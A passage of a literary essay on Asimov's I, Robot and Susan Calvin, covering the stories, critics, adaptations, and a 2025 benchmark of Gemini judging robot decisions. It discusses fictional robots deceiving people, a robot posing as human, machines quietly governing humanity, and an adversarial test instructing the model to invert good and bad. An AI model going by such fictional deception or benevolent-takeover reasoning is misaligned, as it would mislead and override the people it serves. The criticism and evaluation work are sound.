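Calvin cannot ask the Brain directly what is wrong, because any blunt mention of death might ruin it and strand the men. She asks roundabout questions for hours, and notices that it turns sullen when she presses it and laughs when she brings up the jump. When she finally asks whether the jump will hurt the men, it goes quiet, then complains that she spoils everything. She realises then that it has been playing a practical joke.

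Calvin explains that matter cannot exist during the jump, so the equations showed the passengers dying, and this had broken Consolidated's machine. Because she had played down death, the Brain could look at the equations again and see that the passengers would come back to life at the other end. The strain still unbalanced it slightly, and it turned to humour as an escape.

Calvin tells the staff meeting that all of this was her fault. That is generous, since the Brain might have broken down without her reassurance. The meeting ought to worry that a few soothing words from someone familiar changed how much human deaths mattered to the Brain, because the First Law is supposed to be unbreakable. Nobody at the table treats this as a defect. They talk about letting the Brain have a little more fun before they send the ship to Consolidated.

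### A robot or a very good man

Calvin knows that Herbie, the Nestors and the Brain are machines, but in "Evidence" she does not know whether Stephen Byerley, a district attorney running for mayor, is one. Francis Quinn, a political fixer, wants to stop Byerley from winning. His investigators have never seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep. Quinn believes that the real Byerley was crippled in a car accident, built a robot double, and now lives with it, posing as its old teacher.

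Calvin brings an apple in her purse when she goes to meet the candidate, Byerley. He guesses that she has brought food, and he eats it. Lanning is delighted, but Calvin says it proves nothing, because anyone who could build such a perfect imitation would also have given it a way to eat.

Calvin tells Quinn that there are two kinds of proof. One is physical, by dissection or X-ray, and Byerley blocks it by insisting on his right to privacy. The other comes from his conduct. Every positronic robot obeys the Three Laws, so if Byerley breaks one, he is not a robot. If he keeps them all, he may be a robot or he "may simply be a very good man", because decent people also protect others, respect proper authority and look after themselves.

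Lanning objects that no robot could be a prosecutor, since prosecutors send people to prison and to their deaths. Calvin replies that Byerley only establishes the facts and protects society by doing so, while judges, jailers and executioners do the rest. She has also looked up his record and found that he never asks for the death penalty. Googe (2017), in *I Ought to be Thy Adam*, describes the Laws as a practical ethics for humans and robots alike, and Calvin's argument is very close to this view.

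At a rally, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley knocks him down, which by Calvin's own test should prove that he is human, and she drives away calling out to a reporter, "He's human." After the election, she visits Byerley and points out that a robot may hit a man who is "merely another robot". Byerley's old teacher had been away in the country before the election, and Lanning had said that a humanoid robot takes about two months to make, so the teacher may have built the heckler. The blow therefore doesn't prove that Byerley is human unless somebody has checked that the heckler was, and conduct alone cannot show whether someone is a human or a robot.

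Calvin never says when she thought of this. If she already suspected it at the rally, she misled the voters in favour of a candidate she wanted to win. Earlier in the story, though, she told Lanning that she would rather resign than lie for the company. In 2057 she tells the reporter that she thinks Byerley was a robot, that nobody can ever prove it, and that it makes no difference.

### Her judgement as a scientist

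Calvin is very good at working out how a situation looks to a particular brain. She asks for exact details, and she knows what a result doesn't prove, as with the apple. Her predictions are less reliable. She wrongly assures the president of U.S. Robots that the Brain will reject the dangerous sheet, and she wrongly expects sixty-two robots to throw themselves on the cables. She does better after something has gone wrong, partly because she is willing to drop a theory.

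Calvin's deceptions are easy to defend in the case of Nestor 10, which was lying to her. They work because robots generally believe what people tell them. But she reminds Bogert that robots learn from experience, and she doesn't seem to wonder what they might learn from being deceived.

Calvin's readiness to destroy robots is harder to defend. She has the other modified Nestors scrapped although Bogert had found nothing wrong with them, but there she can at least plead safety. She destroys Herbie in anger, and loses the only witness who knew the answer to the question she had been assigned to investigate.

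Shmoop asks how her love of robots fits with this callousness. Most likely, she loves their design. Robots are decent because the First Law makes them so, and she tells Bogert that without it, the first order anyone gave a robot would end in that person's death. He accuses her of a Frankenstein complex, an unexpected charge against someone who likes robots better than people. Her attitude is consistent, but it makes her too trusting of any robot with its First Law intact. She tells Byerley that a robot in office would be incapable of harming people, or of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice. Yet Herbie, whose First Law was intact, hurt her more deeply than any human in the book does.

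### The later cases

The book ends with Calvin's death, but Asimov "couldn't help bringing her back", and by 1964 he had published four more stories about her. In "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951) she has a small part, supervising the trial of a handsome household robot that a lonely wife falls in love with. "Risk" (1955) returns to Hyper Base. "Galley Slave" (1957) was Asimov's favourite of the Calvin stories. In "Lenny" (1958) she grows attached to a robot with the mind of a baby. According to Asimov Reviews, this is the only story after "Liar!" in which she shows any warmth. "Feminine Intuition" followed in 1969.

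In "Robot Dreams" (Asimov, 1986), Calvin settles a case in one conversation. Her colleague Linda Rash has a robot, Elvex, that says it dreams. Calvin orders it not to move, speak or hear until she says its name again, so that the two women can talk freely, and then questions it. In Elvex's dream the First and Second Laws do not exist, and the Third is only "A robot must protect its own existence", without the clauses that put humans first. A man appears and demands freedom for the robots in Moses's words to Pharaoh, "Let my people go!" When Calvin asks who the man was, Elvex says that it was the man itself, and she shoots it.

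Elvex has harmed nobody and can tell its dream from reality. Calvin's reason for shooting it goes back to Hyper Base, where she argued that the Nestors subconsciously felt superior to humans. That was a guess about robots with a damaged First Law. Elvex knows all three Laws when awake but dreams of a world without two of them, which is about the best support her guess ever gets. If the Laws don't govern part of a robot's brain, destroying Elvex is a reasonable precaution. But other robots might have the same hidden part, and she has destroyed the only one known to be able to describe it.

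Critics disagreed about the story. The Kirkus review of *Robot Dreams* called it "anachronistic and ephemeral", while naming "Little Lost Robot" as one of the best Calvin stories. Asimov Reviews rates the story more highly because it raises the question of whether people have any right to design intelligent beings as slaves. The same review says almost anyone could have taken Calvin's part, although the ending is more poignant because she is the one who fires.

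### The cold spinster

Shmoop also describes the usual complaint that Calvin seems like a stock character, the frigid woman scientist who has given up feeling for her career. "Liar!" best supports this complaint. At thirty-eight, she calls herself "a shriveled sixty" emotionally, and she puts her rouge on badly. When she sounds wistful, Asimov writes that "some of the woman peered through the layer of doctorhood", as though she could not be a woman and a doctor at once. Herbie deceives three experts in the story, the two men by appealing to their professional pride and Calvin by appealing to her wish for a husband.

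Asimov Reviews agrees that Calvin begins as a plot device. Asimov needed someone whose feelings a robot could hurt, and he chose a lonely spinster. The critic thinks her rage at Herbie rescues the character. Her coldness turns out to be a pretense, but by the later stories it has become real.

The case for Calvin is that she repeatedly solves the central problem of a story by knowing more than the men around her, which few women in the science fiction magazines of the 1940s did. Women were also scarce in Asimov's own university department. Caldwell, who had taught there since 1922, was the only woman among its senior chemists, and she did not become a full professor until 1948. Shmoop defends Calvin by saying that she always reaches the answer first. This is nearly true, though Bogert works out the physics of the jump before she does.

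Asimov also shows what Calvin's colleagues think of her, and he doesn't always take their side. Bogert tells the general at Hyper Base that she is "an extreme neurotic" who understands robots because she hates people so much. He says this while his own test is failing, and she later finds the robot with a plan of her own. But the narrator is hardly kinder about her looks. Asimov caricatures the men too, with Lanning's eyebrows and Bogert's smooth hair, but he never builds a story around whether anyone could love them, as he does with Calvin.

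In 1964 Asimov called Calvin "a forbidding creature", closer to the popular idea of a robot than any of the robots he had invented, but said that he had fallen in love with her. He never gave her another romance like the one in "Liar!".

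## Reviews, adaptations and influence, 1951 to 2026

### From entertainment to scholarship

In 1950 Asimov was known mainly for his Foundation stories, about the fall of a galactic empire. No magazine editor had thought any of the nine robot stories important enough for a cover illustration. The first reviewers of *I, Robot* liked it, mostly as entertainment. On 4 February 1951 the *New York Times Book Review* called it "an exciting science thriller", but said it might not suit people whose nerves the atomic age had already "made raw". In the April issue of *Galaxy*, the anthologist Groff Conklin found it "continuously fascinating" and had no reservations. P. Schuyler Miller recommended it in *Astounding* that September for its puzzles, humour, "warm character" and most of the values of "plain good writing".

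Miller's approval is not very surprising, since he was reviewing for the magazine that had first published eight of the nine stories. The unsigned notice in *Startling Stories* for May 1951 is better evidence of the book's appeal, because its reviewer found the book excellent reading even though he admitted that the whole idea of robots left him "singularly gelid", or cold. John S. Harris of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* wrote that if science fiction had any practical value, it was in stories like these.

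Later critics mostly disagreed with Miller about the characters. Joseph Patrouch complained in 1974 that nobody finishes an Asimov story feeling he has lived among real people, and Jean Fiedler and Jim Mele (1982) found "Robbie" wooden and predictable. But Donald Watt (1977) thought the characters were the main attraction of Asimov's major fiction. "Robbie" still won a 2016 Retro-Hugo, an award science fiction fans give to work from years that had no Hugos.

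### Are the robots really safe?

By the 1970s, scholars usually held that *I, Robot* had answered *Frankenstein* by showing robots that help people and do not turn on them. Gorman Beauchamp attacked this view in "The Frankenstein Complex and Asimov's Robots" (1980), arguing that the stories justify the fear of robots they are supposed to reduce.

Beauchamp starts from Asimov's claim that a robot is only a machine with safeguards. He argues that such a machine would not need a law against hurting people, because it does only what its makers program it to do, and they can leave harm out of the program. Laws are for beings that can choose and are inclined to do what the law forbids. If the First Law is necessary, the robots must have wills of their own, and Beauchamp finds evidence of them in "Little Lost Robot", where Calvin says that robots resent their masters and that only the First Law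 keeps them "slavish".

The claim that a mere machine needs no law is weak. A pressure cooker has no intentions, but it needs a safety valve, and Speedy, who resents nobody, nearly lets two men die. Programmers also cannot simply leave out harmful actions, since they do not know in advance which actions will cause harm. Beauchamp's argument from Calvin's speech is stronger. Calvin, the book's leading expert, describes a robot that would kill the first person to give it an order, which is not the industrial product that Asimov presented in his essays.

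Beauchamp's larger argument is that kindness does not make a ruler safe. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" replace the individual human being in the First Law with humanity, and Beauchamp compares them to the pigs in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, who amend the farm's rules at night to suit themselves. People have often excused atrocities as a service to humanity. He thinks benevolent control is more frightening than Frankenstein's monster because it is more plausible, and that Asimov wrote this warning without meaning to. He misremembers parts of "Evidence", including which Law a robot would break by hitting someone, but these errors barely affect his argument.

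Beauchamp's conclusion that there is "little to choose" between the monster and the Machines goes too far, since the monster murders people and the Machines only cause a few managers to lose their positions. But the Machines have kept to small harms because those have been enough so far, and nothing in the revised Law rules out larger ones.

Two other critics disagreed about whether the robots have any freedom. Maxine Moore (1976) read them as creatures with a fixed range of choices and only an illusion of free will, much like human beings in the Calvinist doctrine of predestination. Donald Palumbo (2000) read the robot stories and novels as being about overcoming one's programming. The human detective in the later novels has to get over his phobias, and the robots have to get past the literal wording of the Laws. Palumbo traces this theme from Nestor 10 to the Zeroth Law. Beauchamp regards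 this as a safeguard failing, but for Palumbo it is closer to growing up. Nestor 10 is a poor starting point, though, because people had weakened its First Law before it did anything, and the Machines fit his account much better.

Alessandro Portelli's 1980 article is subtitled "Laws of the Text, Laws of Production, Laws of Society". The Laws are laws of the text because they generate the plots. They are also terms of employment for workers who cannot refuse an order or leave. *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, an academic article on the robot stories, treats the Three Laws as the command structure that a slave society would need, and argues that Asimov sets up this structure in order to take it apart. It concludes that the Laws cannot work between separate masters and slaves, and that slavery is therefore logically impossible. The stories support only the weaker claim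 that the Laws break down in unusual cases, since Robbie, Speedy and sixty-two of the Nestors go back to work, and U.S. Robots makes money.

### What adapters did with Calvin

Calvin first appeared on television in 1962, when Maxine Audley played her in a British version of "Little Lost Robot". The BBC followed with "The Prophet" (1967), based on "Reason", and "Liar!" (1969), and later wiped both recordings. Calvin does not appear in Asimov's "Reason", but the adapters added her to "The Prophet", where Beatrix Lehmann played her, evidently because they thought she connected the stories.

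The American writer Harlan Ellison based a whole screenplay on that idea. Warner Bros. had optioned the book, and Ellison worked on the script from December 1977 to December 1978, while Asimov advised him on the science. He modelled it on *Citizen Kane*, the 1941 film in which a reporter tries to understand a dead newspaper owner by interviewing people who knew him. Ellison's reporter, Robert Bratenahl, is investigating a rumour that Stephen Byerley was Calvin's lover. His search leads into versions of Asimov's stories. Ellison added Calvin to some that had not included her and expanded her role in others.

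This changes the purpose of the frame. In the book, the reporter wants human interest but Calvin tells him about her cases, so he learns a lot about robots and little about her. The screenplay makes Calvin herself the mystery. Ellison describes her as plain, with "a towering strength in her face", and wanted Joanne Woodward for the part. He looks for the origin of her low opinion of people and decides that she is more or less right. The supposed affair with Byerley is a clever invention, because Asimov's Calvin could be expected to trust a man only if he may be a robot.

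Asimov thought Ellison's script would make "the first really adult, complex, worthwhile" science fiction film, but nobody made it. Critics have generally blamed the cost and the special effects of the time, while Asimov blamed a quarrel in which, by his account, Ellison "reacted violently" instead of diplomatically to changes the producers suggested. Either would probably have been enough to stop the film. *Asimov's Science Fiction* serialised the screenplay in 1987, and it came out as an illustrated book in 1994.

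Twentieth Century Fox's 2004 film *I, Robot* began as *Hardwired*, an unrelated script by Jeff Vintar. The film-makers added the Three Laws, some of Asimov's names and the search in "Little Lost Robot" for one robot among many identical ones. They dropped the interview that frames the book, and Calvin, played by Bridget Moynahan, became the partner of a detective played by Will Smith. Frederik Pohl joked that the film had kept only the title and the Three Laws, neither of which was Asimov's idea.

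The writer Alan Shapiro is more generous. He argues that the film adapts no single story but produces a new example of the pattern behind all of them. His argument has some merit. VIKI, the film's central computer, decides that humans are ruining the Earth and cannot be trusted with their own future, which is close to the Machines' reasoning. But VIKI sends an army of robots into the streets, while the Machines never need one, and Byerley can hardly prove that they have done anything. The violent takeover gives the film's heroes something to fight, but the film loses the question of whether they should resist.

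After Asimov's death, his estate asked Mickey Zucker Reichert, a fantasy novelist with a medical degree, to write three prequels about Calvin. Reichert, the first woman authorised to write fiction based on his novels, named them after the Laws: *To Protect* (2011), *To Obey* (2013) and *To Preserve* (2016). Her Calvin is a young doctor starting work at a Manhattan hospital in 2035, when Asimov's Calvin would be fifty-three, so the prequels contradict the chronology of the 1950 book. Like Ellison, Reichert wanted to know how Calvin became the woman in Asimov's stories, which Asimov had explained in about a page.

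### Engineers, companies and lawmakers

The stories' best-known influence on real technology was on Joseph Engelberger, who built Unimate, the first industrial robot. According to Clarke, Engelberger traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. But he was twenty-five when the book came out, so he more likely read the stories in magazines, where five of the nine had appeared before he turned twenty. He later invited Asimov to write the foreword to his handbook *Robotics in Practice* (1980).

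Asimov was proud of the connection and made a large claim for it, writing that he had unknowingly begun "a chain of events that is changing the face of the world". Engelberger's account shows that the stories gave him an interest in robots and perhaps a career. They did not give him a design, because Unimate was a programmable arm that repeated movements in a factory and could not recognize a human being.

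Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described a more intellectual debt to Asimov. After Asimov died in 1992, Minsky told the *New York Times* that since reading "Runaround" in 1942, when he was fourteen, he had never stopped thinking about how minds might work. This too is a memory from decades later, but it fits the story, which is about what goes on inside a machine that is behaving strangely.

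The modem maker USRobotics took its name from the fictional robot maker in Asimov's stories. Reference works often call the name of Honda's walking robot, ASIMO, a tribute to Asimov, but Honda explains it as an abbreviation of "Advanced Step in Innovative Mobility". The resemblance alone does not show whether Honda intended a tribute.

De Cooman and Petit (2023) note in *Asimov for Lawmakers* that many emerging laws on AI mention the Three Laws. They ask whether legislation should do so, given that Asimov's stories are about the Three Laws failing. Legislators could still learn from the failures, such as the secret weakening of the First Law in "Little Lost Robot".

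### Robopsychology outside fiction

*Hacking with God* (Bátfai, 2020) credits Asimov with inventing Calvin's profession, robopsychology, as a fictional science and argues that it is becoming a real one. Bátfai, a computer scientist at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, complains that people who use the word have concentrated on ethics and on how humans get along with robots. He wants the field to study machine intelligence itself, as psychology has studied human intelligence.

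His practical proposal is a shared language. He thinks that ordinary speech is too imprecise for communication between humans and advanced machines, and offers an artificial written language based on formal logic. "Mice hate cats", for instance, becomes

∀*x* ∀*y* ((Mouse(*x*) ∧ Cat(*y*)) → Hate(*x*, *y*)),

or "for any animals *x* and *y*, if *x* is a mouse and *y* is a cat, then *x* hates *y*". Each symbol then gets a number, and each number a pattern of dots, which people would read and write with the help of software. Bátfai hopes that a computer game might teach the language to large numbers of people.

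This is an untested sketch and has little to do with diagnosing a particular machine, but it shares one of Calvin's concerns. She makes Black repeat his order word for word because the trouble began with loose language, and Bátfai would like to prevent such trouble by making loose language impossible. AI has since developed in the opposite direction, and people now give AI models most of their instructions in everyday words.

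Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, came closer to Calvin's practice of setting a machine a problem and seeing what it chooses. They asked a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to list works in which a robot or AI makes an important decision, and it named 824 films, television programmes, novels and scientific books. For each decision, the model described the situation, what the machine did, and other actions it could have taken, good and bad. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

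The researchers tested models on only a small part of this material, 51 questions drawn from six works, one of which was "Runaround". Three people judged whether each of the 264 answers was desirable, and the main results use the 189 answers on which they all agreed. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same answers, sometimes with a set of rules, or "constitution", in its instructions. In a second, adversarial test, the instructions also told it to swap its ideas of good and bad. The scores give the percentage of answers on which it agreed with the human judges:

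| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| The Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| The Three Laws with the Zeroth Law | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| The Three Laws after one revision by Gemini | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction, after ten revisions | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The fictional machines' actual decisions agreed with the judges only 21.2% of the time. Asimov's three Laws did well for rules written as a plot device, and a revised version of them got the highest normal score in the table. But 95.8% is only nine more answers out of 189 than 91.0%, and the revision made the Laws much easier to subvert. The improvement over having no rules is also uncertain. The model had to determine whether an answer broke the rules when it was given them, and whether the answer was desirable when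 it wasn't. Sermanet and colleagues admit that the second question is harder.

The Laws probably held up better than "Do what is best for humanity" in the adversarial test because they are more specific. A model that has swapped good and bad can interpret "best" to mean almost anything, but it has less room to reinterpret an order to obey. The most resistant set of rules in the table was over 300,000 characters long, which would make it tedious for a person to check.

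Sermanet and colleagues conclude that the common plot in which a machine misunderstands its orders does not match modern AI, and suggest that a generally capable AI is unlikely to make such mistakes. Their test cannot support conclusions that broad. Gemini had already learned the stories, and it wrote the questions from memory and got some plots wrong. It also judged answers it was given, which is easier than acting well over a long task. Nestor 10 answered as well as any other robot in Calvin's interviews, and Speedy, who understood his order, would probably have passed this test.

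### The book as a forecast in 2026

*Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus in September 2026, called the puzzles in the stories "frighteningly and increasingly relevant", citing cases that link chatbots to psychosis and suicide. The headline overpromises, since the article mainly argues that Asimov showed how hard it is to apply the Laws without disaster, because harm has no universal definition and a robot may have to weigh one person's injury against another's. It describes the Zeroth Law as a "doomsday clause" that would let robots excuse atrocities for the greater good.

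Nautilus also surveys what researchers have proposed in place of fixed laws. The computer scientist Stuart Russell would give a machine the single aim of satisfying human preferences, keep it uncertain about what they are, and have it learn them by watching people. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen want a mixture of rules and learning, because each has serious flaws on its own. Robin Murphy and David Woods place responsibility on the people who design and use robots.

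Herbie has a great advantage over Russell's proposed machine because it can read what people want directly from their minds instead of having to watch them. It still does harm, because what Calvin wants to hear is not what she would want if she knew the truth. Russell's machine would also have to learn that difference, and he acknowledges that his approach has difficulties.

The book did not predict well how people would make AI safe. Asimov's engineers design the Laws into the brain from the start, so Calvin can begin by assuming that the First Law is there. In "Little Lost Robot" she says that removing it altogether would leave the brain completely unstable. Developers of commercial chatbots train a model on enormous amounts of text and then adjust it with human or AI feedback, often using a loose list of principles and a few firm rules for the most dangerous subjects. They have to test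 the finished model to find out how far it follows those principles and rules.
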